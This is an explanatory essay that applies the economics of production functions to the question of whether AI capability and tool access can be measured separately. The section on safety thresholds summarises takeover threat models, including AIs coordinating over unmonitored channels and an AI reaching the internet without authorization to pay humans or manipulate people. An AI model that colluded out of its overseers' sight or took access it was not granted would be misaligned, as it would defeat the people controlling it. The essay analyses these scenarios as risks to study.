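# Worker ability, tools and output: what the economics of productivity implies for measuring AI capability and affordance

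## How economists combine ability and tools, and why the question arises for AI

A worker's output depends partly on the worker and partly on the tools. A carpenter who cuts 40 boards a day with a hand saw might cut 100 with a table saw, without becoming more skilled. Economists describe such cases with a production function, which gives the output from each combination of inputs. In textbooks the inputs are usually labour and capital, but they can also be a worker's ability and tools.

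People who assess artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because what an AI system achieves depends on both the trained model and the tools its operators connect it to, such as a web browser or an email account. Researchers disagree about whether to measure the model and its tools separately or combine them in a single number. The economics of production is much older than this disagreement and has exact terms for the issues it raises.

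Suppose an apprentice in the same workshop cuts 20 boards a day with the hand saw and 40 with the table saw. The table saw adds 20 boards to the apprentice's day and 60 to the experienced carpenter's. Economists call this addition the marginal product of an input, meaning the extra output that comes from more of that input while every other input stays the same. Ability and tools are complements here, because more of one raises the extra output gained from the other. They are also substitutes, because more of one can make up for less of the other. The apprentice with the table saw cuts 40 boards a day, as many as the carpenter with the hand saw. Two inputs can be both complements and substitutes, in varying degrees.

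The elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks introduced in 1932, puts a number on that degree. Take all the combinations of ability and tools that yield the same output. An employer who moves along them gives up some ability and makes up for it with tools, and as ability grows scarce each further loss usually takes more tools to repair. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of tools to ability, divided by the percentage change in the rate at which tools must replace ability. If that rate barely moves however lopsided the mix becomes, the elasticity is large, and at infinity the inputs are perfect substitutes. At zero, extra tools cannot make up for missing ability at all. (Some economists keep the word "complements" for elasticities below one and "substitutes" for those above.)

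### The constant-elasticity formula

One family of production functions covers the whole range. Write A for ability, K for tools and Y for output:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ can take any value up to 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ) whatever the amounts of A and K, so economists call it constant. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) sets out the general version, with any number of inputs and unequal weights, and derives three familiar special cases from it. When ρ is 1, the elasticity is infinite and output is the plain average of A and K. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and output approaches the square root of AK. As ρ approaches minus infinity, the elasticity approaches zero and output approaches the smaller of A and K.

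Let each input be either 1 or 4.

| Ability (A) | Tools (K) | Average (ρ = 1) | Square root of AK (ρ near 0) | Smaller of the two (ρ towards minus infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Other exponents give intermediate values. For example, when ρ is −1, the elasticity is one half and output in the lopsided rows is 1.6.

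The table also shows how strongly the inputs complement each other. Under the average, raising K from 1 to 4 adds 1.5 whether ability is low or high, so the inputs are not complements. Under the square root, it adds 1 for the weak worker and 2 for the strong one. Under the smaller-of-the-two rule, it adds nothing for the weak worker and 3 for the strong one. The share of the increase in output from 1 to 4 that came from tools is therefore clear only under the average, where each input accounts for half. Under the square root, whichever input rises second appears to contribute twice as much as the one that rose first, and under the smaller-of-the-two rule it appears to contribute everything.

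The top and bottom rows are the same in every column because A and K are equal in each of those rows. When both equal x, the two terms inside the bracket add up to x^ρ, and the outer exponent turns that back into x, whatever ρ is. A record of workers whose ability and tools had always improved in step would therefore fit all three rules perfectly. Economists can tell the rules apart only by observing a strong worker with poor tools or a weak one with good tools.

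Economists face a similar difficulty when they study labour and capital. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) used simulations to find conditions under which data can identify both the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change, meaning the tendency of progress to favour one input over the other. The received wisdom was that data could not identify the two together. Estimating the production function together with the equations for a firm's best choice of inputs worked better than relying on a single equation. The input-choice equations add what firms pay for labour and capital, which a series of outputs does not contain.

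The weights in the formula also depend on the units used to measure the inputs. Embrey gives the example of a goldsmith who combines 100 grams of gold with a month of skilled labour, each costing $4,000, so gold's true share of the cost is one half. With the exponent at ½, the weight on gold is 1/11 if gold is measured in grams and 100/101 if the same gold is measured in tonnes. Embrey's remedy is to measure each input relative to a chosen baseline, so that the weights equal the true shares at that baseline. Setting both weights to one half in the formula above rests on such a choice, because it makes ability and tools count equally wherever A equals K. Unlike gold, ability has no agreed unit, in either carpenters or machines.

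### Capability, affordance and scaffold

For an AI system, the counterpart of a worker's ability is capability, meaning what the system can do regardless of the access it currently has. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, when it has sufficient resources and someone has drawn the behaviours out as well as possible. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Neither definition fully separates capability from tools, just as it is hard to describe a carpenter's ability without mentioning a saw. The first depends on which resources count as sufficient, and the second on what the system has to work with when it tries.

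The counterpart of tools is affordance, a resource or opportunity that lets an AI system act on the world, such as internet access. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) uses the word in this sense. Stix and colleagues give email as an example. A system may have the ability to correspond with people but cannot use it without the technical means to send and receive messages. They distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorizations to use what is available. A system might have the technical means to reach a social media site and read its posts but lack permission to publish any.

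European regulators make a similar distinction between capabilities and affordances. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (in the Future of Life Institute's online edition) lists possible sources of large-scale risk. It includes "capabilities to use tools" under capabilities, and "access to tools" under affordances, along with computing power and access to physical systems. Testing under the chapter, however, involves both. Developers who sign the code commit to adjusting tools and surrounding software to bring out what a model can do, and to matching the tool access they expect the model to have in use. The chapter also allows for versions of the same model that differ only in the tools they can access.

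The same fact about an AI system can count as a capability or an affordance, depending on whose definitions are used. Stix and colleagues count permission to run code as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI systems that act on their own, counts executing code as a capability and uses "affordances" for the system's components and design. The rest of this report uses the definitions given above, which treat access as an affordance.

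A model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs other software, called the scaffold, to use tools. The scaffold supplies the model's context and tools, carries out its actions and determines when the model stops. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes this cycle for programming work. The scaffold sends the user's request to the model, executes the actions the model requests, and feeds the results back so that the model can continue.

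There are two common ways to offer tools within that cycle. One is a structured catalogue, where a model proposing a code change, for example, picks the matching entry and fills in the details. The other is a short list with a command line, a few file operations and a note that the usual programs are installed, which leaves the model to compose commands from what it already knows. A command line is very useful to a model that knows those programs but of little use to one that doesn't, so the tool and the knowledge are complements in the economist's sense.

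Many papers use "harness" for the same thing. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" first referred to what developers assemble before the model runs, such as instructions and tool definitions, while "harness" increasingly covers the whole layer around the model. Some writers keep the two terms separate, but the distinction tends to disappear because software often reassembles the scaffold's contents while the model is running. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness broadly, including where the system stores its working state, when it checks its results and how it recovers from failures.

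On that definition, a scaffold gives a system access to tools and also does some of what a manager does for a worker, such as setting out the task, keeping the notes in order and deciding when to stop. This makes scaffolds hard to classify. An operator who improves the notes gives the system no new access to the outside world, yet the system may now finish jobs it used to abandon. Read strictly, Stix and colleagues' definition implies that the system already had this capability and that the operator only drew it out.

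The model and the scaffold mostly develop on separate schedules. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that updating the scaffold can fundamentally change how a coding system behaves even when the model stays the same. But it also notes that developers reportedly optimize some models for particular scaffolds during training. A measurement of such a model's ability may already include the effect of one set of tools.

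### Where the line between safe and dangerous AI falls

The distinction matters more because people need to know when an AI system becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, base their case on such a threshold. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods: Before, when an AI cannot kill everyone and researchers survive their failed tests, and After, when an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. They argue that alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, has to be complete Before and hold After, but that no one can test it thoroughly under the conditions of After. They describe an AI that has crossed the threshold as "powerful enough and capable enough".

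Power and capability are different things, and the supplement contains examples of each. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and first try him out as mock dictator of a town. The test is a poor one because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. Only Bob's power differs between the two posts. In other passages, the mind itself changes. They argue that an AI's thinking is liable to change a good deal as it grows into a superintelligence, and that any smarter successors it builds would probably differ internally from the system that researchers had studied. Power and capability both change in their reply to the idea of tricking a weaker AI into believing that it could win. They answer that an AI that falls for fake weapons is not the same as one that builds a real weapon and understands it in detail.

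It matters whether the two periods differ in the model's access or in its ability. If only access differs, researchers can test the same model they will later release, but not how it behaves once it has the real options. People can also withhold access. If ability differs, the tests Before were run on what is effectively a different model, and keeping the later one off the internet may or may not help.

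Joe Carlsmith, writing while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, draws the line more exactly in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He ties the "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, safety depends on what the AIs choose to do rather than on what they can do. Carlsmith's argument makes this ability relative to the rest of the world. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever gets such an advantage, by keeping the rest of the world sufficiently empowered through spread-out power and robust defences. The same AI could therefore have the advantage in a fragile world but not in a sturdier one.

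Carlsmith also considers groups of AIs that could take over only by working together. Whether they have the advantage may depend on whether they can communicate through unmonitored channels, which is a matter of affordance. The point at which AIs gain the advantage may not be sharp, because any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and successive systems could each have a better chance than the last.

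Carlsmith quotes a list of dangerous cases by Yudkowsky in which AIs rely on ability and granted access to different degrees. The first AI is smart enough to build a nanosystem, a working machine at the scale of molecules, and its operators have explicitly authorized it to do so. The second has no such authorization but is smart enough to get onto the internet anyway and pay a human to put together the ingredients for one. The third can treat people as manipulable machinery and needs only some two-way channel to them. Each AI relies more on ability and less on granted access than the one before, but even the third cannot act without a channel.

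Stix and colleagues define their threshold, a "state of vulnerability", as the point at which a system has both sufficient capabilities and sufficient access, including access it could obtain independently. They expect both to grow over the coming years, because capabilities will probably keep improving and economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give better systems broader affordances and permissions. This forecast is plausible, but it would make the separate effects of capability and access harder to measure. If it is right, the record of AI deployment will consist mostly of the top and bottom rows of the table, with each generation both more able and better connected than the one before, and steadily rising output would fit every value of ρ.

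The safety question concerns the rows where A and K are unequal. Suppose that catastrophe becomes possible at an output of 1.5, and that a laboratory builds a system with A = 4 but holds K at 1. If output is the average of A and K or the square root of their product, the system still exceeds that threshold, at 2.5 or 2 respectively. If the smaller input determines output, output stays at 1 and withholding access works. These figures are invented, and the goldsmith's grams and tonnes show why no particular figures deserve much weight. But a laboratory that relies on restricted access is in effect making an assumption about the elasticity, even if it has not measured it.

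Four views of how ability and tools combine lead to different answers about the line between capability and affordance. The first is that a worker and their tools form a single unit, so performance belongs to the pair and it makes little sense to ask what either would achieve alone. The second is that ability and tools are separate inputs, which can be measured and controlled separately even where the output needs both. The third, which is stricter, is that the scarcest input determines the output. This is close to what economists call O-ring production, in which one botched task can ruin the whole product. The fourth is that an able system acquires the tools it needs, by persuasion, purchase or theft, so a limit on access lasts only until the system is able enough to get round it.

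## The view that a worker and their tools form one unit

Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* makes the fullest case for treating a worker and their tools as a single unit. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was studying how computers might help people with problems too complex to hold in their heads. He started from how people manage without computers and concluded that they almost never work unaided. Someone with ordinary senses, muscles and wits who had grown up without cars, telephones or libraries could not drive through traffic, phone a friend or borrow a book. They would lack the artifacts, the language and concepts that go with them, the methods for getting things done, and training in all three.

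Engelbart treated a trained human being and that person's language, artifacts and methods as one unit. He assumed that this whole system has the capability and does the work. For example, an office memo has to be planned, developed, composed, copied out and distributed. If the memo is only a paragraph, the writer can do the first three steps mentally and needs equipment only for the last two. For a long memo, the writer uses pencil and paper from the planning stage. How much of the work a person does mentally therefore varies with the memo, even when the person and the available equipment stay the same.

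A new tool also changes the other steps in the work. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any typed passage the writer sweeps it over. The writer could then quickly write a first draft in any order, rearrange it afterwards, and so take on more complicated arguments. The gain from such a machine depends on how much its owner reorganizes their work around it, and Engelbart expected people to reorganize gradually, as factory owners had done with the electric motor. He used the word "synergism" for combinations whose total effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Economists would call the parts complements. The apprentice in the workshop gains 20 boards a day from a table saw alone and 20 from experience alone, but 80 from the two together.

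Engelbart tested how much a simple tool matters by tying a pencil to a brick and timing the writing of a short sentence. *Augmenting Human Intellect* reports times of 7 seconds with a typewriter, 20 with an ordinary pencil and 65 with the brick, which fell to 42 when the writing was larger. Engelbart thought that a civilization with no better pencil than this would have kept its commercial and government records differently, and that the effort of calculating or setting out a long argument would have put many people off. He hypothesized that, in general, the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work, though he claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for this.

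The brick test keeps the writer fixed and changes the tool, which is how an economist would find a tool's marginal product. It shows that output depends heavily on the tool. To show that the writer's contribution can't be measured separately, Engelbart would have needed to test more writers. If the fastest writer with a pencil were also the fastest with a brick, writing ability would keep its meaning whatever the tool. But if neater writers were faster with the pencil and writers with stronger arms were faster with the brick, there would be no single ranking of writers. Engelbart gives only one time for each tool, which is consistent with either result.

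Engelbart also stopped short of the extreme version of the view. The person and the artifacts are the only physical parts of the system, he wrote, so the system's capability ultimately depends on theirs, and a designer can list the basic capabilities of each separately. But the list for the person is short, because Engelbart counts a capability as basic only if nobody can usefully change it. The distance a finger can stretch is basic, while its speed and coordination, which training improves, are not. What remains without language, methods and training would hardly help anyone predict who writes the better memo. I think the view is strongest here, because although a human ability free of all tools may well exist, it is not the ability that employers pay for or examiners test.

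### Notebooks, cockpits and the boundary of the mind

Engelbart treated tools as partners of the mind, but the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that some tools are part of it. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to find the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, which they could have done in their heads.

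Clark and Chalmers concluded from such cases that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would not hesitate to call thinking if it were done inside the head. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he wants to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and sets off. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that both already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before Otto checked his notebook and Inga her memory, and that Otto's belief was in the notebook. It matters to their argument that the notebook is always at hand, that Otto can consult it easily and trusts what it contains, and that he accepted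 each entry before writing it down.

Otto's notebook qualifies under the parity principle because it does the job of Inga's memory, which makes it a substitute for memory. Perfect substitutes are the one case in which economists can say cleanly how much each input contributed, so a doctor could test Otto with and without the notebook and take the difference as a good measure of the notebook's contribution. But the example weakens the case for treating the test without the notebook as the one that shows what Otto can really do, because he takes care never to be without it.

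Aviation offers a better case for inseparable inputs. As an airliner slows to land, the crew extend panels that enlarge its wings, and each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which also depends on the aircraft's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the anthropologist Hutchins (1995) described how the crew of a mid-sized jet keep track of these speeds. They look up the card for the aircraft's weight and slide small markers around the rim of the airspeed dial to the speeds listed on the card. The pilot flying then only needs to see where the needle is among the markers. UC San Diego's *How a cockpit remembers its speeds*, a guide for students, lists other features that Hutchins identified, including the division of mental labour between people and the safety gained by doing the same work twice.

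Testing these pilots' memory for numbers would reveal little about whether the aircraft will fly at the right speed. Hutchins concluded that even detailed knowledge of the individuals' properties is not enough to infer the outcome. For this task, he treated the cockpit as the unit that has the memory.

Because of the word "alone", that conclusion can be read more weakly to mean that the pilots' abilities still count but a full account must also include the cards, markers and procedures. That would be a reason to measure those things as well as people. The cockpit as a whole is also hard to describe. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later study, argues that Hutchins's approach improves on studying pilots one by one but falls short of describing the joint system.

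The philosophical claim drew a sharper attack in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, where Adams and Aizawa argue that a thing does not become part of a mind by being connected to one. Thinking that it does is a mistake philosophers call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The paper opens with a joke about it, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of looking only at how a thinking person uses a pencil or a Rolodex and ignoring what goes on inside it.

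In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark denies that he ever credited the pencil with thoughts. He says that no single brain cell thinks either, and that one could make the same joke about a cell in a monkey's visual cortex that "thought" it saw a spiral because it was coupled to the monkey. For Clark, the larger system does the thinking, and the question is which parts belong to it. His reply answers the joke but leaves open how to settle that question. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) defends Clark and Chalmers, and lists the lack of an agreed mark of the cognitive as the other main criticism. Piredda reports that Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the body but deny that any does.

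For measurement, it matters little whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, as Clark argues, or not, as Adams and Aizawa argue. Either way, Otto cannot find the museum without it, and a thief can take it. We need evidence to know how performance changes when people gain or lose a tool, and some of it comes from the history of writing and calculation.

### Writing with and without school

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt proposed an idea similar to Engelbart's hypothesis about symbols. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), they argued that alphabetic writing changed how people reason. Writing lets readers compare statements and notice contradictions. Around 1900, outsiders wrote down a story from Gonja, in northern Ghana, in which the founder of the state had seven sons, one for each of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two divisions had disappeared,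 and storytellers gave the founder five sons. People who rely on speech can change their account of the past in this way without noticing. Goody and Watt thought that written records, above all in ancient Greece, had helped people separate history from myth and develop formal logic.

Others drew a stronger conclusion, which Literacy Research Commons (2021) describes as the idea of a "great divide" between the reasoning of literate and non-literate people. If this divide existed, it would considerably strengthen the one-unit view, because writing would have fundamentally changed how its users think, and nobody could say what a literate person's ability would have been without it.

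The evidence for a divide came mostly from comparing schoolchildren with children who had never been to school. In one such study, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort objects into groups and explain their choices. Those at school changed the basis of their sorting more readily, for example from colour to function, and could say why the objects belonged together. But they had both learned to read and gone to school, so either literacy or schooling could explain the result. The table of ability and tools in the previous section illustrates the same problem.

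Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, found literacy separate from schooling among the Vai of north-western Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier and passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. They used it for letters, business ledgers and lists of gifts at funerals, and learning it did not involve mastering a body of knowledge that other people lacked. Scribner and Cole worked among the Vai from 1973 to 1978, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Spinuzzi's (2018) review of their 1981 book.

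Scribner and Cole first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those behind the claims of a divide. People with more schooling did better, but those who could read the Vai script did no better than those who could not read at all. They then tried a narrower idea, that literacy makes people better at analysing language itself. Readers of the script did slightly better on some tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but not on most. Scores on the tasks also barely correlated with one another, which makes it doubtful that the tasks measured a single ability.

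For the last stage, Scribner and Cole watched what Vai readers did with the script and designed tests to match. Literate men wrote and received between one and forty letters a month, and a good letter has to make sense to someone far away. So the researchers taught people a simple board game with little explanation and asked them to describe it to a listener who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave much fuller descriptions than men who did not, both aloud and in a dictated letter. They also tended to begin by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, as Vai letters do.

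The other test was based on how the Vai script is written and read. It has no spaces, uses one character per syllable, and leaves out the tones that distinguish many words. Readers work out a line by repeating the syllables aloud until they recognize the words. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken up either into words or into syllables. When the sentences were broken into words, people who knew the script did no better than people who didn't. When they were broken into syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

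Practice with the script probably produced the advantage, because the advantage appeared only on tasks that the script had given people practice in. The men were not randomly assigned to learn the script, so those who learned it may have been sharper to begin with. But sharper men should also have done better on the reasoning tests, and with the sentences in words as well as those in syllables.

These results count against the idea that writing changes the mind as a whole. They also suggest that ability can sometimes be measured separately from a tool, because people who had used a tool as powerful as writing for years reasoned about as well as neighbours who had never used it. Its lasting effects on them were real but narrow. A Vai trader with a ledger could keep accounts that his neighbour could not, but most of that advantage depended on having the ledger.

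However, the tests of abstraction and verbal reasoning gave consistent results only among people who had been to school. For everyone else, doing well on one test did little to predict doing well on another. Scribner and Cole attribute this to the extensive practice school gives people in treating each new problem as an example of a general type. If so, the tests did not measure an ability that exists before any training, and "general reasoning" became a measurable trait only in people whom school had equipped for it. On every task, some people who could not read also scored as well as those who could.

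The study also doesn't refute Goody and Watt, who were writing about what happens to a society over centuries. Scribner and Cole tested individuals in a society that used writing for a few purposes. They make this distinction themselves, and expected that as the uses of writing became more numerous and complex, the specific skills would add up to something like the general abilities other psychologists had described.

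### Calculation by hand and by machine

Calculation is easier to measure than writing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 devices with a person using pencil and paper. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, set the speed of hand calculation at one, roughly the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. The figures here are medians for the devices of each period.

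| Period | Speed (by hand = 1) | Cost per million computations, in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.000047 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.00000000014 |

Until the Second World War, computing improved at about 3 percent a year, close to the average for the whole economy. Improvement sped up around 1944. By 2006 the cheapest computing cost about seven trillion times less than calculation by hand.

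In the slow early period, the operator's skill still mattered a great deal. The Burroughs company, which made adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk who needed nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand could do it in a minute and a half by machine. This was advertising, but a factor of six is in line with the table. In Tokyo in 1946, the Japanese postal ministry's champion abacus user competed against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. To add 50 numbers of three to six digits, the abacus user took an average of 75 seconds and the calculator operator 120.

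Nordhaus puts the champion's speed at about four and a half times that of ordinary hand calculation. Japanese licensing exams from the 1950s suggest that an abacus user at the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster than someone working by hand. A speed for the abacus that doesn't specify the user would therefore mean very little. A defender of measuring workers and tools separately could reply that the comparison lacks the champion's speed at adding on paper. That speed would show how much of the advantage was a general gift for arithmetic and how much came from pairing that person with that tool.

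When two clerks work with pencils, one who adds twice as fast as the other is worth about twice as much. Once electronic computers could add billions of times faster than either, that difference became worth almost nothing. Computers were a substitute for human ability in arithmetic, and they were cheap enough to make that ability economically irrelevant.

"Computer" was once a job title. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed computers, many of them women, to do calculations by hand or with desk machines. Electronic computers made the profession obsolete, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018). Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* describes how the title passed to the machine and its human operator became a programmer. During the Second World War, 80 women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated the paths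 of shells, and in 1945 six of them moved to programming ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

Something similar happened at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, which became part of NASA. Its segregated West Area section employed Black women as computers, and Scientific American's *The Story of NASA’s Real “Hidden Figures”* reports that members of the section later became engineers, programmers and managers. Dorothy Vaughan, who had run the section since 1949, joined the division that worked with electronic computers and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*. Because later writers chose them to celebrate, these careers are a poor guide to how many human computers found such work.

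They do show that the meaning of ability changes with the tools. In 1943 a good computer was someone who could do long calculations quickly and without mistakes. Twenty years later, it was more useful to be able to turn a problem into instructions for a machine. A ranking of staff by the first skill need not match a ranking by the second, which is the kind of evidence the brick test lacked. Vaughan evidently brought something of her own from one job to the other, perhaps a grasp of the mathematics behind the sums, which a test of arithmetic speed would have been a poor way to find.

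A related limitation of Nordhaus's index is that it leaves out software, programming languages and other complements of the machine, which he acknowledges were an important part of the growth. For early machines, the index relies mainly on addition and multiplication, which a person can do by hand, but the test used for machines around 2000 included quantum physics simulations that nobody would have attempted on paper. A person without the machine produces nothing on such tasks, so asking how much the person contributes without it gives no useful answer.

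### Power in place of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They propose discussing power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. Many arguments about dangerous AI rank minds by intelligence, with humans above other animals and future machines above humans, which they think is the wrong thing to measure. People today are biologically similar to people of the distant past but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools, so a fair comparison should compare a future AI with people who have AI of their own, not with people working unaided.

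Power in this sense is close to a joint quantity, since it depends on both what someone can do and the means available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the capabilities of AI systems to keep increasing indefinitely, but they treat a capable system's acquisition of power as a further step. They propose intervening at that step by limiting what people let AI systems control, which requires someone to distinguish capability from access. Their argument therefore treats people and their tools as one unit when explaining human history, but treats capability and access as separate inputs when proposing how to keep AI safe.

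A critic can object that in all the historical cases a person uses the tool. An adding machine does nothing until a clerk presses the keys, and Otto's notebook is no help until he reads it. An AI system with a scaffold can choose a tool, use it, read the result and choose another with no person involved. If a worker and their tools form one unit, then so do a model and its scaffold, and the power belongs to a unit with no human member. Some researchers already treat test scores as belonging to the model and scaffold together. More capable AI would then add to people's power only while people controlled it.

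I find this objection persuasive against the historical argument taken by itself. From the pencil to FORTRAN, tools have enlarged what their users can do, but none of those tools could itself be a user. However, the objection does not show that a system that could be a user would be free to act. That depends on what its operators connect it to and whether it could get further access without them.

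Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work. They mainly argue that changes in people and organizations, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. Engelbart's writing machine illustrates the same point on a smaller scale, since a better tool yields little until its users rearrange their work around it. The point would hold less well for AI systems that could do the rearranging themselves. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as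 the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

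## The view that ability and tools are separate inputs

Even Engelbart, who credited the work to the whole system, listed the person's basic capabilities and the artifacts separately. Most economists go further and account separately for what workers bring and for their equipment. Employers hire people and buy tools in different markets, and can change one without the other. The two inputs can be measured separately even if neither would produce much alone, just as a surveyor can measure a field's length and width separately although its area depends on both.

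However, the surveyor can't say how much of the area comes from the length. Measuring two inputs separately is easier than dividing the output between them. An employer who knows the production function can predict the output of an untried pairing, such as the apprentice with the table saw, from the two measurements alone. The measurements also help the employer decide whether to spend money on training or on saws. A single figure for the carpenter and saw together does neither. But economists have often wanted to divide the output as well, and separate accounts most easily go wrong at that step.

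### Growth accounting

Robert Solow set out the standard method for dividing it in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). He wanted to know how much of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 came from giving workers more capital. He assumed that

Q = T × F(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is hours of labour, and T is a multiplier for everything else that raises output from the same capital and hours. It follows that, for small changes,

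growth of output per hour = growth of T + c × growth of capital per hour

where c is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Nobody can observe c directly, so Solow took it from data on incomes. If firms compete, and each keeps renting machines until the last one only just pays for itself, then capital earns its marginal product and c equals capital's share of national income. That share was about a third.

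Suppose output per hour rises by 2 percent in a year and capital per hour rises by 1.5 percent. Capital contributes a third of that 1.5 percent, or half a percentage point. The remaining 1.5 percentage points are the residual, which Solow credited to T because nothing else in the equation could explain it.

Solow did this for every year and multiplied the results together. Output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275 in constant dollars, while T rose by a factor of 1.809. Dividing $1.275 by 1.809 gives $0.705, which is what an hour's work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the T of 1909. On this calculation, extra capital accounted for 8 cents of the 65-cent rise, about one eighth, and the residual for the other seven eighths.

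The calculation adds the capital first. Adding the rise in T first gives $0.623 × 1.809, or $1.127, which leaves 15 cents for capital, nearly a quarter of the rise. Both answers are arithmetically correct. They differ because about 7 cents came from the combination of more capital and a higher T, and that amount is attributed to whichever input is added second.

The residual also combines several sources of growth. Solow measured labour in hours, so an hour of an engineer's work counted the same as an hour of a porter's. If the workforce became better educated, the gain went into T, along with gains from better-organized factories and any improvement in machines that the capital figures missed. Solow acknowledged this, and used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function. His division therefore does not separate ability from tools, because the residual contains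 much of the ability and some of the quality of the tools.

Solow could use wages and profits to weight his inputs. AI developers have no equivalent weights, because the price of running a model and the price of a browser are poor measures of what each adds to a finished task.

### Equipment, skilled workers and unskilled workers

In 1969 Zvi Griliches divided labour into skilled and unskilled, which removed some of the ability from the residual. Comparing regions with different mixes of skill, he found evidence that equipment complements skilled labour more than unskilled, a pattern economists call capital-skill complementarity. If it holds, cheaper equipment raises the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. It need not hold for every technology. In American manufacturing in 1880, the factories with the most capital employed a larger share of low-skilled workers, which suggests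 that their machines replaced craftsmen.

The hypothesis later helped to explain a puzzle about wages. *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality* (Maliar, Maliar and Tsener, 2022) reports that the number of skilled workers in the United States rose from 7.4 million in 1963 to 56 million in 2017, while unskilled workers rose from 62.3 million to 93.6 million. This should have made skilled labour relatively cheaper, but the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages, grew by about 0.6 percent a year.

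Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (1997), in *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, explained the puzzle with a production function that puts one constant-elasticity formula inside another. The inner formula combines equipment E and skilled labour S into a composite X:

X = (λE^ρ + (1 − λ)S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The outer one combines X with unskilled labour U, and then with buildings B:

Y = T × B^α × (μU^σ + (1 − μ)X^σ)^((1 − α)/σ)

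Here λ and μ are weights, and α is the share of income that goes to buildings. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour is 1/(1 − ρ), and between equipment and unskilled labour it is 1/(1 − σ). Capital-skill complementarity means that σ is greater than ρ.

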